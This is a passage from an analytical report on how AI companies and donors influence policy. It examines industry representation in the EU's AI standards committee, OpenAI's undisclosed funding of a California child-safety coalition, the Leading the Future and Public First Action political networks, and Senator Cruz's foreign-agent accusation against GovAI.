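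The Commission says it can't see who employs the experts either. Its officials have access to the committee's online platform, which lists the national body that appointed each expert but not their employer. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) mentions that the list also includes contact details. A company email address would often reveal the employer, but the Commission would have to compile the information one address at a time.

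Some companies hold roles that give them more influence than ordinary members have. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require heads of delegation to present their national body's agreed position. But an expert on the committee said that a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages others to object, or support a proposal without enthusiasm.

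In February 2024 the whole committee met in Microsoft's Dublin office, with the Irish standards body as co-host. Amazon sponsored the meeting in Turin that November. When asked about the Dublin meeting, the European Commission replied that the national body hosting a meeting chooses the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

For company employees, the evidence of ties and funding is strong, because the company pays their salaries. Direction is also likely, since representing the company is part of their job, but no published instructions show what any of them was told to say. The evidence of concealment is weakest. Microsoft is unlikely to have expected to hide its role when the committee was meeting in its office. Most of the concealment comes from the forum's rules, which hide a company's role whether or not the company cares about staying hidden.

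### Counting the members

Of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory identified as involved in JTC 21, 55 per cent worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The Observatory had no official list, so it searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21 or whom other members described as involved, then added a few names from conference programmes and similar sources.

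More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. Euronews (2025) reported at least three from Google, but two of them had recently left the company. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

The sample is incomplete, because the Commission says that more than 200 experts have registered. If there were exactly 200, the study missed 57 of them. Assuming it classified the others correctly, companies and consultancies would make up 39 per cent of the committee if none of the 57 belonged to them, and 68 per cent if all did. The study therefore shows that business is heavily represented, but not that it has a majority.

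Some kinds of members seem likely to advertise their role in JTC 21 more than others, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think so. A consultant can win clients by mentioning the committee on a LinkedIn profile, while a civil servant or trade unionist gains little from it. But a company that wanted to keep its presence quiet could ask its staff not to mention the committee. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

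Some national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, which gives a check that doesn't depend on LinkedIn:

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France's national AI committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain's national AI committee (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
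| ISO committees in general (2004 study) | About half, including consultants | Less than 10% | 3% |

In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed committee members come from industry, and the Dutch company Philips has more branches on the committee than all civil society organisations combined have seats. Corporate Europe Observatory also made these counts, but others can repeat them from the published membership lists. The counts support its general picture, at least for the countries that publish such lists.

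A later survey, which JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent to members in March 2025, seems to contradict the study. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged that industry provided the majority.

Both counts could be accurate for the same group of people if consultants were classified differently in each. Companies and consultancies together make up a majority of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory counted, but the companies' share would be only 38 per cent if the 24 consultants had called themselves independent. Members of civil society groups may also have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness. The results are on the committee's internal platform, so outsiders can't see how many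 people replied or what "independent" meant.

Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, so it also has an interest in the outcome. Its study describes the standards bodies as "stuffed with experts from tech corporations", and six months later the group made a formal complaint about the process. Its hostility doesn't make the count wrong, and it published the study's method and limitations. The interviews need more caution than the numbers, because the most striking remarks are anonymous and several of the named critics work for organisations that compete with companies for influence on the committee.

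An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people really follow the work and at most five write the standards, so the number of people an organisation sends is a poor guide to how much of the text it writes. A trade union with one energetic expert may matter more than a company with four who seldom speak, though a company can more easily afford to let someone work on standards full time. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy on, say, data quality can offer it as the starting point. Kris Shrishak, who took part for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, explained that the closer the standard is to a company's own policy, the easier it is for that company to comply.

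### The Commission's defence and the Ombudsman's decision

The European Commission argues that JTC 21 needs industry. Standards writers have to turn a legal phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into a test that an engineer can run, and many of the people who can write such tests work for companies that build AI. A committee of lawyers and campaigners might write requirements that nobody could apply. Companies will also be the main users of the standards.

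The Commission adds that it supervises the process closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission has decided to assess the finished AI standards with its own staff. It used Ernst & Young for earlier standards, but that would have been awkward here because the firm has people on the committee.

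The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in European standards work. The consumer body ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC gets €366,000, for all subjects and not only AI. The four organisations have no vote on the standards, but they can hold other posts. The small-business organisation SBS, for example, leads the working group responsible for several of the main AI standards. Public money might make these organisations reluctant to criticise the Commission, although ETUC has done so. Delegates can look up the grants, unlike a consultant's list of clients.

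In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients and open the minutes to the public. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail, and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

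The legal argument was about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the court had found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards. The European Commission replied that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell standards. In April 2026 Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided whether the same public interest applies to documents from the drafting stage.

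If the Commission is right, citizens are entitled to read the rule but not to know who argued for it. They can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the experts have made most of the choices by then.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It pointed out that such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI. This is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but it doesn't justify keeping the interest secret, because an expert can name an employer and still take part. About disclosure, the Commission said only that its effect on the standards bodies' business model would need study.

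Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and that it was trying to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so. Her office headlined its press release *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

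The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of breaking its duties, so her decision doesn't support the claim that companies have captured the process with official help. It also doesn't establish that the committee is balanced, or that its members know who pays the consultants they work with. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private bodies like CEN and CENELEC, and even her suggestions to the Commission are not binding.

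In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of the whole European standards system. According to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian news report, the reform would cut the average time for writing a standard from about six years to four, add transparency requirements and strengthen the duty to involve civil society, academics and public authorities. It would also make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system. Using these would save time but could bring in texts from bodies where European consumer groups and unions have no seat. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to approve the proposal.

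### How one requirement became a standard

The best-documented AI standard so far concerns quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products.

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), already had an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 and edited by a Microsoft employee. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the AI Act. Companies that sell in many countries, including many European exporters, would prefer to follow one standard everywhere. The request also fit usual practice, because CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC to give international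 standards priority if they meet European needs. In 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international standards.

The difficulty was that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company's recruitment tool wrongly rejects some disabled applicants. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the company could weigh the likely fines and bad publicity against the money the tool saves. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not it costs the company anything.

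Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the European work by more than a year. In the end the experts agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and write the rest themselves. The Commission supported the critics and ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for Article 17.

The Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 also edited prEN 18286 for JTC 21. But SBS led the working group, and ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed from the beginning. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, described the resulting draft as "home-grown".

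The public in Germany could comment on this draft until 20 April 2026, according to DIN (2026), which sold copies from €149.80. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard as EN 18286 on 12 July. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission decided to cite it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers that follow it are now presumed to comply with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, and it was the first standard to reach that stage for the AI Act.

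The large American companies appear to have lost on the main question. They wanted ISO/IEC 42001 but got a different standard, which the Commission has accepted as meeting the Act. They may have done better on the details. Comparing the two texts would show which sentences JTC 21 kept from the international standard, but not who argued for keeping them, or whether a national delegate who did so worked for Microsoft. Logeart's method can't fill that gap because it relies on published comments, and JTC 21 doesn't release its working documents outside the committee.

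The companies may also have gained from the delay. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amending law gives the late standards as one reason, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 down because they preferred to work at the international level.

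No published document supports the suspicion that companies deliberately delayed the standards. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, attributed the slow progress to the difficulty of agreeing on what each standard should cover. The committee had to define acceptable risks to fundamental rights for the first time, so it would probably have been late anyway. The companies had reason to welcome the delay, as did small European firms that weren't ready to comply.

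### States in ISO, IEC and the ITU

Governments have more direct routes into international standards than into JTC 21. In ISO, each country's standards body has one vote. China's member is a government agency, so its votes are openly official. The American member, ANSI, is a private non-profit in which companies play a large part. The Chinese and American positions in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, therefore come from two quite different kinds of body.

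A company's nationality is an unreliable guide to state influence. At the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's study, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. This is weak evidence of Chinese state influence, because the American standards body ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, and under ISO's rules the secretariat nominates the chair. Employees of Huawei, the Japanese company Fujitsu and the American chipmaker Nvidia led some of the working groups, where the leader decides whether there is consensus.

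Companies seem to have been more successful in SC 42 than in JTC 21. One expert who knew both committees said that industry lobbying often kept ISO and IEC standards to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. The same expert said that nobody had challenged SC 42's definition of risk until it came up in the European committee, where it would have had legal effect. The four European organisations with EU grants have no automatic right to attend SC 42 meetings. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed letting the Commission require a harmonised standard to be drafted entirely within the European system.

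The EU left ETSI, a third European standards body, out of its 2023 request on AI, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. But four Huawei employees and many Americans then took part in JTC 21 through the national standards bodies.

Governments are the full members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, but companies can also join and submit proposals under their own names. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. Chinese companies sell surveillance equipment in the same regions, and a standard based on their products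 would help them win contracts.

The leak showed what the companies wanted, but not that governments had accepted it, since a proposal becomes an ITU standard only after the members approve it. It also didn't show that Beijing had told the companies what to propose. State direction is plausible for China Telecom, which the state owns, but all three companies had commercial reasons for their proposals. The ITU restricts these documents to its members, so the other members could see who had written each proposal but the public could not. A health or interior ministry that later adopted the standard would see it published under the ITU's name.

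## How have AI companies and donors worked through advocacy groups?

In April 2026, the public learned that OpenAI was paying for a coalition of child-safety groups in California, after someone the coalition had emailed for support showed the message to a reporter. Some of the coalition's own members had not known about the funding. Campaign groups find it harder than standards committees to keep their papers private, because they have to ask strangers for support.

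### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

The coalition grew out of a dispute about chatbots and children. In autumn 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that the nonprofit Common Sense Media had written, so Common Sense proposed a similar ballot measure. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reports that OpenAI put forward a rival measure in December that largely repeated existing law. Both measures provided that the one with more "yes" votes would win. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block the stronger measure.

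On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would require chatbot developers to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop their systems from simulating romance with children. Common Sense gave up some demands, including a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites.

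OpenAI supported the measure publicly from the start, but the people the campaign later approached for endorsements were told much less about that support. The *San Francisco Standard* broke the story on 1 April, and *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026), a post on a VPN company's blog, retells it most fully. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the coalition, legally a political action committee, on 8 January, and OpenAI provided all of the coalition's funding.

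| Date in 2026 | Message | What it revealed about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Joint announcement with Common Sense | Named OpenAI as a partner |
| February | Emails to child-safety groups | Described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense"; OpenAI appeared in legally required small print on an attached flyer |
| March | Emails asking groups to endorse general principles | Nothing |
| 17 March | Coalition's homepage and membership page | Nothing |

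The membership page listed fourteen organisations at the launch. Two resigned when they learned who was paying, and a third learned of the connection from the *Standard*'s reporter. The leader of one nonprofit called the emails "pretty misleading". Futurism reports that Josh Golin, who runs the children's group FairPlay, found out before joining and refused. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a summary of an NBC Bay Area story in which OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, wrongly implying that the coalition had existed first.

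Coalition members and an OpenAI executive responded in a statement to the *Standard* that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and child safety, according to a French account, *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. Their statement defends the campaign's aim but doesn't explain why the emails left out the funder.

Of all the AI cases reported so far, this one comes closest to a proven front organisation. OpenAI clearly funded the coalition. It very likely directed the coalition too, because its own lawyers created it, though nobody has published an instruction to the public relations firms that sent the emails. A careful reader of the February flyer could have found OpenAI's name, but the concealment still misled people who work on the subject full time. Tom Lyon, the University of Michigan economist who helped to develop the model of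 secret subsidies in the permit hearing, looked at the coalition's website for the *Standard* and said that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

The motive is less certain. Gizmodo and Zukas both point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also has a leading role in a company that sells age verification, which the measure would have made more valuable. Nobody has shown that this influenced the campaign, and OpenAI had a more obvious interest in the rules on liability. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and other organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because they believed it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT.

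The *Standard* found the principles in the March emails vague but fairly uncontroversial, so some groups might have endorsed them with OpenAI's name at the top. But they might not have wanted to be seen as OpenAI supporters while others in their field were fighting its measure. Common Sense's name helped with this because the group had recently opposed OpenAI.

By then the campaign had moved from the ballot to the state legislature. Its emails named members of the state assembly as collaborators, but those members told the *Standard* they had not discussed any bill with the coalition. When a later child-safety bill, SB 1119, reached Newsom, OpenAI wrote to him about it under its own name.

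### Leading the Future and Build American AI

The AI industry's largest political network includes both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. In US federal politics, a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors, while a 501(c)(4) may campaign on issues without naming them.

Its super PAC, Leading the Future, opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that it was spending millions of dollars on at least 48 congressional races. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, an investor in OpenAI, gave a total of $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape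 as cash piles up* (2026).

Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the nonprofit Build American AI as an offshoot of Leading the Future that would run advertisements for federal instead of state regulation of AI.

In May 2026 *WIRED* published an investigation by Taylor Lorenz into an influencer campaign for Build American AI. Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, had been offered money to join it. According to her findings, as quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. A staff member at SM4, the agency that ran the campaign, said the goal was to shift public debate subtly. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that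 campaigns against large technology companies, adds that the agencies sought out "left-of-center" influencers. These influencers' followers would probably have been more suspicious of the same message from an industry group.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* notes that SM4 also told Lorenz it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of the two people who run Leading the Future. If so, there is evidence of direction as well as funding, and it came from the contractor within months instead of from an archive decades later. But it is evidence of direction by Leading the Future, not by any AI company.

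Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, found that another of Build American AI's contractors had used invented AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that it had not known a vendor was using them and had dismissed the vendor. Johnston and Lorenz then connected Build American AI to two X accounts that posed as each other's enemies. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of those people and answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle.

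Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors ran several accounts like "John Doomer". Unlike an ordinary astroturfing account, "John Doomer" made AI safety advocates look dangerous. A congressional aide who saw it might have become more wary of the next safety group that asked for a meeting. The admission does not establish whether the nonprofit's managers asked for the accounts.

Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleging that two of Leading the Future's affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, paid for services through shell companies to hide what they were buying. The allegation comes from a group that wants stricter campaign finance rules. If it is correct, reporters will have more trouble using public filings to find the next SM4.

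### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI's staff asked the same question. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, to clarify the relationship, an employee told Transformer. On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

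OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It said that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It also called on advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing.

Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, gave the most direct evidence against the statement. On 3 May he told Transformer by text message that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who was in charge, he replied that the corporate funders "all have a say", but that they dealt with Vlasto and his co-leader Zac Moffat, who ran Leading the Future and financed Build American AI through it.

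Lehane also advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles believe that he picked Vlasto, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when Transformer asked. The two organisations then took similar positions on state AI safety legislation. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill, soon after OpenAI did. Leading the Future spent millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, but later supported the act, which OpenAI had praised.

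However, both organisations deny that OpenAI has given any money, and the super PAC's filings name the Brockmans, not the company. Lehane says he was consulted at the beginning and is no longer involved. Leading the Future has often agreed with Andreessen Horowitz where the firm and OpenAI differ, and another group that the firm backs opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The two organisations changed position at about the same time, but they may have done so independently after noticing that voters wanted more regulation.

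Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI either, but this could be true even if some of their $25 million had reached it through Leading the Future. Outsiders can't check, because Build American AI is a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

It is well established that OpenAI's president paid for the network and that OpenAI's policy chief helped start it. Whether the company itself gave money is disputed, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI gives the network instructions now. But many people in Washington think the network speaks for OpenAI. The policy strategist Dave Kasten, quoted in Obsolete, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. The *New York Times* reporter Teddy Schleifer has explained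 that a personal donation is convenient for a company because the company can claim credit for it or disown it as needed.

By the autumn, Brockman was complaining that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company", according to an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. He also said in the message that he and his wife had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that the couple had earlier pledged a second $25 million.

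OpenAI's June statement is also hard to reconcile with what happened in California. The company wrote that it had made no donations to super PACs and would keep making its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". The first claim can be accurate, because a state committee for a ballot measure is not a super PAC. But two months earlier, the *Standard* had reported that OpenAI's lawyers had founded a committee whose website didn't mention OpenAI, and the company didn't address this in its statement.

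### Public First Action

An AI company also backs the opposing network. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), in 2025 to campaign for AI safeguards. It works with three super PACs: one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan.

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February. A second announcement in July (Anthropic, 2026) brought the total to $40 million and specified that none of it could be used to influence candidate elections. Anyone who hears the group argue for regulation can therefore find out that a developer which favours regulation funds part of its work.

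Public First Action's other donors are much harder to identify. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* showed that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor, and its gift could not be spent on federal elections, so this money must have come from other donors. If they had given it directly to the super PACs, the law would have required disclosure of their names. Public First Action declined to identify them, as a matter of general policy.

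The share from unnamed donors has probably grown. On 30 June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who confirmed that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about three-quarters of the total had come from other donors.

Anthropic's condition also restricts the effect of its money less than it appears to, because a group can change how it spends money from other donors. Suppose a group has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on candidates. If a company gives it $5 million for education only, the group can spend all of the other $10 million on candidates. The company would keep its promise, but the group's spending on candidates would double from $5 million to $10 million.

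Public First Action's network backed both candidates in Ohio's seventh district, according to The New Republic's *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race*. The group included the Republican, Max Miller, in a slate it planned to support with $15 million, while its Democratic affiliate spent more than $512,000 on advertisements for his opponent before the primary. The magazine contrasts this with Anthropic's condition, but no published record shows that Anthropic's money paid for either campaign.

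Anthropic's staff also give in a personal capacity. The named donors to the three super PACs include Jan Leike, who leads the company's work on alignment, and another of its researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. If Brockman's gift is treated as OpenAI's, Amodei's should be treated as Anthropic's, though the distinction between personal and company giving matters less in Amodei's case because Anthropic also gives openly.

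Critics of both networks tend to treat the donor and the group as one. The Tech Oversight Project calls Build American AI's network "OpenAI-funded" in a headline, a claim that is disputed. A Russian news report, *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), attributes plans for the 2028 elections to Anthropic in its headline, but the memo it describes came from Public First Action and its affiliated committees. Anthropic certainly funds the group and obviously agrees with it, but neither fact is evidence that Anthropic wrote or approved the memo.

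Leading the Future's super PAC named its donors, while Public First Action did not, even though it lists transparency as its top policy aim. However, the documented deception, which involved fake accounts and secretly paid influencers, was on Leading the Future's side. The complaints about Public First Action concern its unnamed donors and its choice of candidates.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides before the midterm elections.

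### Philanthropic donors

Much of the money for AI safety research and policy work comes from foundations and wealthy individuals rather than companies. The largest source has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It publishes the recipient, amount and purpose of most of its grants, including those to the organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In 2019 it gave $55 million to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that advises American officials on AI, and Georgetown announced the gift at the time.

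This is more open than the funding of either political nonprofit, but a grant appears in the donor's database, not necessarily on the paper that a think tank hands to a delegate. If a foundation supports six institutes and all six answer the same consultation, the host won't know that they share a funder unless somebody checks the database for each. The institutes may have reached their views independently, but the host would still want to know about the shared funder, just as a standards committee would want to know that seven of its experts share an employer.

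Individual donors can be harder to trace than foundations. Several of the named donors to Public First Action's super PACs have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers and strongly emphasises candour. Transformer asked the largest named donor at the time, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, about the group's unnamed donors. Cohen, who had given $500,000 under his own name, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such arrangements are common, and Leading the Future's supporters could say the same of Build American AI.

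### What crosses borders

AI companies also work through associations and coalitions in Europe, but their involvement is mostly public. While the EU was finishing its code of practice for general-purpose AI in mid-2025, the trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called for a pause in applying the AI Act. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year delay that would have covered the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission refused to delay those rules and published the code a week later.

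The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, which had launched at the Paris AI summit that February. Despite the initiative's European name, its organiser was General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral. A busy official could easily have missed this. But the lobbying was open, even if the name was somewhat flattering, because General Catalyst announced its role and the companies signed the letter themselves.

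No comparable investigation has found an AI company secretly running a group that took part in drafting the code or in an AI summit. Nearly all the proven cases of concealment are American and concern American laws, voters and social media users. Companies may have less reason to hide abroad, where officials often invite them to speak. They may also be easier to catch in the United States. California law required the February flyer to name OpenAI, and federal law required the super PAC's filings to name Brockman. A summit host that invites comments from civil society may not ask who paid for them.

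Domestic positions can still reach international talks, most simply when the company takes them there itself. Five months after the California announcement, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) proposed a global standard on AI safety for young people and an institute devoted to it, and linked the proposal to the G7 summit. In November the company signed a charter on children and AI at the Paris Peace Forum and promised $2 million for a research network, as OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* explains. OpenAI has also used the G7 proposal in California, citing it in a letter to Newsom about SB 1119.

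OpenAI did all of this in its own name, so a G7 official would know whose proposal it was. Citing the California coalition's 14 members as proof that child-safety groups support OpenAI's approach would be misleading, because at least two of them left after learning who was funding it.

Companies can also ask one government to accept another's rules. In *OpenAI #14*, the blogger thezvi quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a parallel framework such as the EU code. The blogger regards the request as an attempt to escape state law, though a company could also reasonably want to avoid proving the same thing twice. If California agreed, any provision of the EU code that a company managed to weaken would be weaker in California too, and a Californian legislator would have reason to ask who had lobbied on the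 European text.

Elections are a slower route to influence. Leading the Future supports candidates who want Congress to override state AI laws, and Public First Action supports candidates who don't. The winning side will help decide what American diplomats can promise abroad, because a government can hardly offer other countries mandatory testing if its own legislature has ruled it out. According to Common Dreams, the *New York Times* found that candidates backed by the four main AI super PACs almost always won. That is weak evidence of influence, since the super PACs spent heavily in safe seats and often chose the front-runner. Public First Action, which is a rival and not a neutral judge, called Leading the Future's results a serious failure after the midterms.

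The influencer campaign had the clearest connection to diplomacy, although its audience was American. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* quotes Leading the Future as saying it works to ensure that "the United States leads the world" in AI. Voters who have watched videos about the Chinese threat may be less willing to accept an agreement with Beijing on testing dangerous models, and members of Congress may notice. Nobody has measured whether the videos changed any minds. If they did, American negotiators would have slightly less room to compromise, and their Chinese counterparts would probably attribute this to public opinion.

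## How well founded are the accusations made against groups in the AI debate?

In the United States, supporters and opponents of AI regulation accuse each other of speaking for hidden sponsors. Some of the accusers are members of Congress who can ask the Justice Department to investigate, so even a weak accusation can cause a small group serious trouble. Most accusers also have a stake in AI policy, though that doesn't make their accusations false.

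### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a British non-profit that researches AI policy. In November 2024, GovAI and Britain's AI Safety Institute hosted a conference in San Francisco about safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set out how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. The conference opened the day the international network of safety institutes finished its first meeting, in the same city.

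Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that week, arguing that GovAI should have registered under FARA, the law that makes agents of foreign principals disclose their political work (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He pointed out that GovAI has its main office in Britain, that most of its officers and directors are foreign citizens, and that it collaborates on research with the British institute. Its staff had also answered American agencies' requests for comment, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington.

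This shows that GovAI is foreign, has ties to a British government body and tries to influence American policy. It doesn't show that the British government paid GovAI or told it what to say. The senator quoted the parts of the law about orders and financing but gave no example of either. There is also little sign of concealment, since his source for the lobbying was GovAI's own annual report and the British government had announced the conference two months earlier. Even if GovAI had been acting for Britain in San Francisco, it would hardly have misled the other participants, because the British institute was the co-host.

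The senator may have had a narrower legal point. FARA also covers agents of foreign organisations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. GovAI itself could be the foreign principal, with its representatives in Washington as the agents. In that case it might have to file paperwork with the Justice Department even if it had never taken instructions from a British official. But the senator presented GovAI as part of an effort by European governments to regulate American technology, and to support that claim he would have needed evidence that those governments directed it.

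GovAI replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*. This denial is no stronger as evidence than the accusation, and GovAI's grant agreements and its correspondence with the British institute would be much better evidence than either.

### Foreign money and data centres

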